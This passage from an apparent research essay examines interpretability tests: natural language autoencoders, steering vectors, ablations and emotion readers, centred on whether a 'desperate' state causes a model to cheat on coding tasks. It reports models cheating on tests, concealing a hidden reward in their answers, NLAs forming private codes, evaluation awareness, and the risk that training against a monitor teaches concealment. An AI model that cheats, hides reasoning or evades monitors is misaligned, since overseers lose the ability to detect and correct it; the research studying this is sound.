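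The size of the edit could also explain the failure. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1, and the reconstructor recovers this scaled vector exactly from the original description but returns (0.52, 0.86) from the edited one.

- The difference Δ is (−0.08, 0.06), with a length of 0.1.
- Direct patching scales (0.52, 0.86) to length 5, which gives about (2.59, 4.28). The activation has moved by about 0.5.
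- Steering at α = 0.5 adds (−2, 1.5), which gives (1, 5.5). The activation has moved by 2.5.

Steering moves this activation about five times as far as the edited description implies. If something similar happened in Opus 4.6, the result there would show that steering along the direction can change the rhyme, but not that a change of the size described would. The Haiku result is better evidence because it needed no amplification.

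### Turning a reward into a penalty

Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector might simply make the model more likely to write that word, whatever it had planned.

The second test avoids this. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

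In the NLA's descriptions, even numbers earned a reward. The researchers took five descriptions of the activation at the token where the formula ended, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting vectors. Steering at that token alone made odd answers much more common. It worked better than steering with a random vector, and the model still answered with a number every time.

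This is a stronger test because the answer doesn't appear in the edit. A vector that promoted the word "penalty" would not by itself favour 37 over 42. The model has to combine the changed information with the rest of the prompt, so the prediction depends on what the description means. The system prompt was also unchanged, so the visible text still supported even numbers.

However, the user had asked for an odd number, so a vector that merely erased the information about the reward would also bring back odd answers. A random vector is a weak control for this because it doesn't target that information. In a stricter version, the user would ask for an even number and the formula would also reward even numbers. A penalty would then give the model a reason to choose an odd number, but erasing the reward would not.

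Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result shows less, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. The state clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs. An edit from "desperate" to "calm" would be ambiguous in the same way, since the new state might act as an instruction to write calmly.

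The behaviour was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Does the edit test the reader or only the writer?

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used the same procedure to make a reusable steering vector for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to question its own work, often with the word "Wait". In each description, Vitenko replaced the prediction of what would come next with one in which the derivation simply continued, then averaged the differences into a single direction and added it at the paragraph breaks of new solutions.

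On 1,319 school maths problems, steering shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The NLA reconstructed reasoning poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats, so an edit can be useful for steering even when the reconstruction misses most of the variance. However, the added vector was as long as the activation itself, which is a very large dose.

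Vitenko also made the opposite edit, replacing the prediction with "Wait, let me double-check that." The resulting direction did not make the model express more doubt, but subtracting the "continue" direction did. The model could therefore be steered towards more doubt, but the description that predicted doubt did not produce the right vector. Testing only the "continue" edit would not have revealed this problem.

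The reader's descriptions partly tracked the model's ordinary behaviour. In correct solutions, the word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of descriptions of activations when the next paragraph began with "Wait", and in 1.7% when the next paragraph showed no sign of doubt.

But Vitenko did not test whether the steering needed these descriptions. A control could use a generic paragraph about a maths problem, with the same edit made to it and both versions passed to the reconstructor. If the resulting vector worked equally well, the steering result would show that the reconstructor can interpret the edited words, but it would be little evidence of whether the reader had described the activation correctly. The rabbit and reward experiments would benefit from the same control.

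### Testing for hidden codes

NLAs can develop private codes like those described earlier. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode, and their FVE went up.

To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the descriptions paraphrased, translated into French or reordered before they were passed to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but both also remove information that a person could have read.

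Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning. This damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as using a description of a different conversation.

These results are good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, although such tests can miss swapped labels.

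### How often the descriptions are false

Many statements in the descriptions are false. One description in the rhyme experiment contained a confabulation, or invented detail. It quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text. About 64% of claims about general themes were right, as were 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the FVE rose.

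Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm findings by other methods, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers. So "desperate" in one description is weak evidence, but the same theme across ten tokens is stronger.

All these checks test claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text. A claim such as "the model is desperate" is about the model's processing, and may be right more or less often than a claim about a Korean chronicle.

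The verbalizer could also make inferences beyond what the activation encodes, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If it recovers "five failed attempts" from an activation, it can infer desperation from that phrase even if the target model has no such state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a similar problem in related readers that answer questions about activations. They can succeed by recovering and paraphrasing nearby text, without reading any deeper state.

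### Does the reconstructor reward the truth?

Training should favour true claims if they improve the reconstruction more than false ones do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this difference by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

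Šekrst and Geld argue that a claim's closeness to the text's subject explains this ordering better than its truth does. The Korean chronicle is the wrong source, but it points the reconstructor towards Korean history. A true claim about the text is usually even closer to the subject.

Denamganaï's main experiment supports them. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor received the NLA's own description and eight descriptions of other conversations. The right description gave a closer match to the activation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model alter a single claim in the description, for example from trademark to copyright. The original gave a closer match than the altered version 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 cases. That result is hard to distinguish from chance.

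The experiment treats the NLA's original descriptions as true, though some of them probably contained false claims. It also covers only one NLA and only claims about the conversation. But it suggests that replacing "desperate" with "determined" in a description could leave its score almost unchanged.

A test of behaviour can still separate such descriptions. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the part of a description that says what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, an experimenter can steer with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model's behaviour matches the edited description. Because steering rescales the difference to a chosen length, even a trivial change in wording yields a strong vector. The experimenter should therefore also steer with the difference between the reconstructions of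 a description and its paraphrase, which ought to have no consistent effect.

Bazzani and Mossing trained for truth directly, adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other measures did not get worse. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which makes false claims easy to avoid. Truth is evidently quite separate from FVE. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that, in one Qwen model, a similar reward made the names in descriptions more truthful but barely changed the reconstructions.

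### What the descriptions reveal

NLAs can nevertheless reveal information that is hard to get otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. The descriptions brought out information that the model represented but did not report well.

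Descriptions also respond to changes in the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions mentioned that the model was being tested. Such mentions were more common in real tests than in ordinary use, and less common after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Their frequency also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model with vectors built without the NLA. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way.

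Descriptions seem less useful for predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and tested whether the descriptions showed that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved for the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, however they changed the method. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs gave no advantage over the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. These results are discouraging for round-trip tests, because the claim that desperation caused the cheating implies that a calm model would not have cheated.

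### Training a pair on false descriptions

A 2026 counter-experiment tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start. Researchers used the published code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one warm start, Claude made its usual guesses about what a model would be thinking. For the other, Claude was told to make every statement false but related to the text. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning.

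In one example, the passage was an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the advertisement listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as materials. It correctly named the passage's last word, "wheat", but said it came from a remark about Japanese pottery.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is true of the model's computation.

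| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start, using Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, but one made plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other. Training made the false descriptions slightly more truthful but the ordinary ones less truthful, so the pressure to reconstruct activations did not reliably favour true statements.

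The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details may account for most of the result, especially the last token, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when told to write falsehoods. When they trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which deals with the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found the same imbalance in an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, where deleting the last paragraph of a description damaged the reconstruction much more than deleting the two before it.

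The other explanation is that the false statements themselves carried information. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for texts about crafts and Roman numerals for texts about libraries, the reconstructor can learn which topic each kind of falsehood indicates. This would be a practical, less tidy version of the swapped labels discussed earlier.

Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. An experimenter could delete the last paragraph from both NLAs' descriptions and compare how much the reconstructor recovers from the rest. If the false statements carry much of the information, it should still recover a good deal.

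The same researchers later tried a warm start in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It quoted badly, but after reinforcement learning it reached an FVE of 0.67 with passages that imitated the tone or subject of the original. The researchers call this a quick experiment and have little confidence in the details, but the result is a further sign that very different kinds of text can score nearly the same.

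The counter-experiment's main limitation is its scale, as it used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth of the documents in the published training set-up. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, even about details, although different models judged the two sets of claims. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA. A larger model may therefore give much better descriptions, but comparing FVE scores would not have shown this.

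### What the Carthage tests show

Two other experiments by the same team are more favourable to the method. They tested whether a warm start could implant an attitude that the target model almost certainly doesn't have. In one, every description Claude wrote ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated this statement. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the total, the statement had disappeared from every description.

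In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, for instance by comparing a list of shops to the city's trading networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with affection.

The likely reason is that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, so the verbalizer gets more reward by using those tokens for something else. Training would probably also have removed one possible error in emotional descriptions, where Claude's guesses made every activation sound anxious.

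Training would not necessarily remove an emotion that Claude mentioned only for certain texts. If Claude wrote "the model is frustrated" whenever a passage contained error messages, the phrase would help the reconstructor recognise such passages, and training could keep it whether or not the target model had any state resembling frustration. Researchers could test this by building a warm start that consistently attaches the wrong emotion to one kind of text and checking whether the verbalizer continues to use it.

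### A reader trained on swapped emotion labels

The small research project *Grounded self-interpretation of functional emotional states in LLMs* compares several measures of emotion in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It includes a reader trained on swapped emotion labels, though not as part of an NLA. Across 60 texts not used in training, the predictions of a reader trained on the correct labels had a correlation of 0.49 with how pleasant or unpleasant each text was meant to be. The correlation was −0.03 for the reader trained on swapped labels.

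Two measures that didn't use the swapped reader still followed the intended emotion. The similarity between the model's activation and an emotion vector had a correlation of 0.51, and the model's own ratings had one of 0.52. Comparing the swapped reader with either measure, or with the intended emotions, would therefore have exposed it. (If the swap had simply exchanged pleasant and unpleasant emotions, the correlation should have been close to −0.49, so it probably scrambled them in a less regular way.)

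The project claims too much when it presents this as an operational test of accurate introspection. A reader trained on wrong labels will probably give wrong answers, and its failure doesn't show that the correctly trained reader describes what the state does in the model. The reported comparison also has no writer trained on the same swapped labels, so it doesn't show whether a complete round trip would have hidden the error.

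## How much a passed test should change our confidence

Suppose the round trip on the coding task works, and writing the "desperate" state into a calm run makes the model cheat more often. The model may use this state when it gets stuck, or the state may affect its behaviour only when written in from outside. The result supports the first explanation only if a state the model uses is more likely to pass the test than one that has an effect only when written in.

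### Putting a number on a pass

If these are the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

odds of use after a pass = odds of use before × P(pass if used) / P(pass if only writable).

The likelihood ratio is the pass rate for states the model uses divided by the pass rate for states that are merely writable. As an invented example, suppose the probability that the model uses a state is 0.30 before the test, so the odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. If used states pass 80% of the time and merely writable ones pass 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. A pass then raises the odds to 0.57, a probability of 0.36. Better controls might cut the pass rate for merely writable states to 10%. The ratio would then be 8, and a pass would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.77.

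| Pass rate if used | Pass rate if only writable | Probability of use after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the controls are so strict that the test often fails even for states the model uses, perhaps because the writer is imprecise. A pass is still good evidence, but a failure is weaker evidence than it is in the row above.

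Repeating the weak test may not help. If the same 60% of merely writable states pass every time, because a strong push makes the model more likely to write the sort of text in which people cheat, then ten passes are no stronger evidence than one. It is better to change the test so that fewer of these states can pass.

### A complete test for "desperate"

A complete test has six steps, and each one targets a different way for a merely writable state to pass.

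| Step | Rival explanation | Result that would count against use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define "desperate" and record the predictions | The experimenter fitted the label to the results | The predicted behaviour does not appear, although the writer is known to work |
| 2. Train the reader and writer separately, on different data | They share an error, such as swapped labels | A writer built from independent data does not produce what the reader's label predicts |
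| 3. Choose a dose within the natural range | Only an unnaturally strong push has an effect | Cheating rises only at doses that no text produces |
| 4. Predict several behaviours, including some that should not change | The vector disturbs the model or favours bad behaviour in general | Unrelated behaviours change as much as cheating does |
| 5. Write into new contexts | The visible text or a quirk of one task explains the effect | Cheating does not rise in other tasks, or the text alone produces the rise |
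| 6. Remove the state from stuck runs | The failure log causes the cheating and the state is a by-product | Cheating continues, and no backup accounts for it |

The experimenter should fix the predictions before running the test. For example, "desperate" could mean that the model strongly favours reaching a goal and represents the honest ways to reach it as becoming unavailable. Writing that state into the model should then increase cheating on impossible tasks but not on easy ones, where an honest solution is available. The experimenter should also record in advance how large a change will count. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) required a gain of 10% to call one steering direction better than another, so they counted their best result for truthfulness, 9.6%, as a failure.

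Our confidence should also depend on whether the test measured word probabilities or the written text. If a model always writes its most probable next word, an intervention can shift the probabilities without changing the text, but when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change a whole paragraph. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers read their results in a fixed order, first checking that the experiment ran properly, then testing whether the effect on the probabilities is specific, and only then looking at the text. A good result at one stage does not make up for a bad one at another. If some dose of the intervention changes the text, this shows only that the method of writing the state into the model works.

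Experimenters who watch results come in may also be tempted to stop when the results look favourable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid under such monitoring. These intervals apply only to a stated mix of inputs and interventions, so a precise score on coding tasks does not establish a precise score for desperation in general.

**Separating the reader from the writer.** Many experiments use one direction for both jobs, but a good reader can be a poor writer. Let Δμ be the average desperate activation minus the average calm one, and let Σ describe how much activations vary within each group. Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions

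w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference between averages, and a small λ favours directions along which each group varies little.

For example, let Δμ = (1, 1), with a variance of 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second. At λ = 0, w is proportional to (0.25, 4). This reader relies almost entirely on the second entry because it is less noisy. If later layers compute the decision to cheat from the first entry, pushing along w will change that decision very little.

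Sadeghi and Becker compared such directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at doses that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that was best for reading the concept was not the best for writing it. For truthfulness, the best reading direction changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best reading direction worked about as well as the difference between averages, so the gap depends on the concept.

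In other experiments, readers barely worked as writers. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), readers could distinguish three types of model behaviour, but steering along a single reader direction did no better than steering along a random one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways to turn a reader of a model's correctness into a writer. In small evaluations, all seven changed the output, but not in the intended direction.

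A failed write is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state, unless the same writer has succeeded elsewhere. The reader and writer should also be trained on separate data with different flaws. If both are trained on stories about money trouble, they may agree about money rather than the emotion. The reader could instead be trained on events that people labelled themselves, and the writer on stories in which nobody is short of money.

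**Choosing the dose.** Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a scale that ties every intervention to a pair of natural runs. Suppose the "desperate" reading is 4 in the stuck run and 1 in a matched calm run. The midpoint is 2.5, and

dose = (reading − 2.5) / 1.5,

so the stuck run is at +1 and the calm run at −1. (This scale differs from the steering dose used so far, which is relative to the length of a typical activation.) Writing the state into the calm run should raise its reading to about 4. Adding 10 instead would give a reading of 11, or a dose of 5.7.

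Ahmad and colleagues found in their experiments on judging statements true or false that many components responded linearly to doses between −1 and +1, but the response levelled off beyond full reversal. Dividing the effect of a very large dose by the size of the dose is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the natural effect.

A small steering dose can be enough to change a model's behaviour if the direction is well constructed. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built a good–bad direction from eight emotions in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. At a dose of 0.01, it changed the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" for film reviews by 0.160 nats, compared with at most 0.043 for 50 random directions. Before they removed the main pattern of variation in neutral text, the same direction changed the preference by only 0.020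 nats. An experimenter who skipped this step might have concluded that the state had no effect at natural doses.

**Predicting what should stay the same.** In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), researchers wrote a new belief into a model that makes recommendations. They predicted which recommendations should change and which should not, then averaged the success rates for the two groups. A vector that changed every recommendation would score 0.5, as would one that changed none. The belief scored 0.77 when written into layers 18 to 25, and a random vector barely changed the answers. In higher layers, a reader could still decode the belief, but writing it there no longer steered the recommendation.

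Steering with a "desperate" vector should increase cheating on impossible tasks without changing the model's accuracy at arithmetic or its honesty on easy tasks. The experimenter should also compare the vector's effects with those of similar emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" made Claude harsher, so harshness alone would not support the specific label "desperate".

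Such predictions are one way to get the lower pass rate in the invented example. Suppose a merely writable state has a 0.6 chance of increasing cheating and a 0.4 chance of satisfying each of two further predictions. If the three outcomes are independent, it passes all three tests with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.1. In practice the outcomes will often be related, because a weak vector that doesn't affect arithmetic probably won't affect easy tasks either.

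**Writing into new contexts.** The new runs should include tasks with a different kind of shortcut, such as summarising a file that will not open, where the model could invent the contents. This step should also include text-only controls and random directions with an equal impact on the output.

### Removing the state from stuck runs

The first five steps do not show whether the state causes the cheating in stuck runs. To test this, the experimenter lowers the "desperate" reading in those runs and predicts that cheating will fall towards the rate in calm runs.

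Setting the reading to zero can lower it too far. In the example above, it gives a dose of (0 − 2.5)/1.5 = −1.67, well past the calm run, so cheating might stop because the model is in an unusually calm state. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing a value with zero, an average or a value from a random text produces a dose that varies from prompt to prompt and that the experimenter doesn't choose. Lowering the reading to that of a matched calm run avoids this problem.

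#### When damage looks like a role

A removal can stop the cheating by breaking the model. If the model can no longer write working code, it cannot write a cheat that passes the tests either. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "downstream breakage" for cases where later components do worse because of a removal. The experimenter should therefore check that the altered model still solves ordinary coding tasks.

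Removing one emotion's direction should also leave other emotions unchanged. *Centered Ablation* (2026) tested this for happiness, sadness, anger and fear. The researchers removed one emotion's direction in the last layer, asked for stories about each of the four emotions, and measured how often the removal changed the model's most likely next word in each kind of story. They found that the ordinary method can remove too little or make the output collapse.

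Khan and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a fair comparison. They removed the space spanned by all eight emotion directions while two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger. Removing a random space with the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

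The two removals differed greatly in size, so this is weaker evidence that the models depend on the emotion directions than it seems. In the smaller model, removing the emotion space changed 4.66% of the activations' squared length, while removing a random space changed 0.77%. The team therefore scaled down the emotion removal until both changed the activations by the same amount. Emotion removal then lowered performance by 2.39 points more than random removal in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger.

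Squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the figures imply that the matched test removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The loss of accuracy shrank roughly in proportion, so its drop from about 9 points to about 2 doesn't show that the rest of the original loss was general damage. Measuring how much of it was would require an equally large removal of something unrelated to emotion.

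These results also don't show that the models rely on emotion. The emotion space contained 57% to 59% of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, measured by squared length, so removing it also removed much of the sentiment information. On film reviews, the extra loss was only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither result was significant after correcting for eight comparisons. The same ambiguity would arise if a "desperate" direction overlapped similarly with "this task is impossible".

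#### When backups hide a role

Removal can also fail to change behaviour that the state normally causes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was switched off, another compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives a simple way to measure this. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3.

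The compensation can be nearly complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the task where it has to name Mary as the recipient. When the researchers removed the main attention heads that supply her name, the backup heads' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Judged by this removal alone, the main heads would seem almost irrelevant.

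Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on in response to damage. In four models, they weakened the neurons that carried much of the true-or-false verdict and measured 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the main signal, and 52 of the 68 responded in the opposite direction. They call these components counterweights because they already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less when it weakens.

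A counterweight can hide a state's role in behaviour. Suppose, for example, that at dose d the "desperate" state adds 5d to the model's preference for cheating and a counterweight adds 1 − 3d.

- In the stuck run, d = 1, so the preference is 5 − 2 = 3.
- With the state at the midpoint, d = 0, so the preference is 0 + 1 = 1.
- With the state at the midpoint and the counterweight frozen at its earlier value, the preference is 0 − 2 = −2.

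Ordinary removal shows a fall of 2, although the state contributed 5 directly. Freezing the counterweight shows the full 5. The same method works on the backup heads in GPT-2. Freezing the eight components that *Conditional Co-Ablation* identified lowered the preference for the correct name by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random ones.

This requires knowing which components to freeze. Freezing everything after the state would also block the route through which the state affects cheating. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic check, using the concept of being alive. After removing the main circuit, the researchers repeated their search on what remained and found almost nothing that could do the same job. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

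If removing the state makes the model cheat less without harming its ordinary coding, that is strong evidence that the model uses the state. If the model keeps cheating, that is strong evidence that it doesn't use the state only if the removal lowered the reading in later layers and neither freezing nor a new search finds a backup.

### When less evidence is enough

Much of this work is unnecessary if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest running emotion readers while a model is in use, so that a strong "desperate" or "angry" reading triggers extra checks or human review. Such a monitor can work even if the state doesn't cause cheating, as long as the reading reliably accompanies it.

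A monitor should instead be judged by its error rate in realistic use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 coding runs involve cheating. A reader that flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest runs will raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms will be right. That may be good enough if each alarm only prompts a quick review, but not if it stops the model. The reader should also do better than an obvious alternative, such as counting failed tests.

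Emotion readings that are reliable on one kind of text may not be reliable on another. Khan and colleagues trained a small classifier to correct the models' judgements of tweets. Adding the eight emotion readings to the model's own answer improved accuracy by 6.26 points in the smaller model and 1.55 in the larger. When they applied the same classifiers to 20,000 Amazon reviews, accuracy rose by 0.52 points in the smaller model and fell by 0.30 in the larger. Testing on a second kind of text would still have been necessary even with proof that the models use these directions.

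The case for using a reader is strongest where other evidence, such as the model's own reports, fails. Ferrara's reader detected the injected pain state almost perfectly in models that reported no change. But a state that accompanies cheating without causing it is risky to monitor if developers also train the model against the monitor. Training might remove the "desperate" reading and leave the cheating. That is less likely if the cheating depends on the state. Sofroniew and colleagues raise the related concern that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to conceal the underlying state.

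Someone who wants to change behaviour needs a reliable writer with tolerable side effects, and can pair it with a separate reader. Sadeghi and Becker steered a Llama model towards "I don't know" on factual questions. This turned 44% of its uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, but also 7% of its correct answers. Steering the model only on questions that a reader had flagged kept 65% of the benefit and turned only 2% of correct answers into abstentions. A simpler rule, based on how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer, kept 90% of the benefit and lost just under half as many correct answers as steering on every question. These gains did not require proof that the model uses either the reader's or the writer's direction when it abstains on its own.

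Readers can also learn to predict the results of interventions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to predict whether replacing part of another run's activation would change the output, and to what. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it. A similar reader for the coding task could estimate whether a calm state would have prevented the cheating. That estimate is closer to what an investigator wants to know than an emotion label, but if the interventions used in training gave misleading results, the reader would learn those too.

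Researchers need the full test, including removal, to claim that the model cheated because it was desperate or that an edit has eliminated the cause of the cheating. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour may work through a route the network does not normally use, and leave the original route in place. The model could then pass every test used to develop the edit and still cheat where the edit has less effect.
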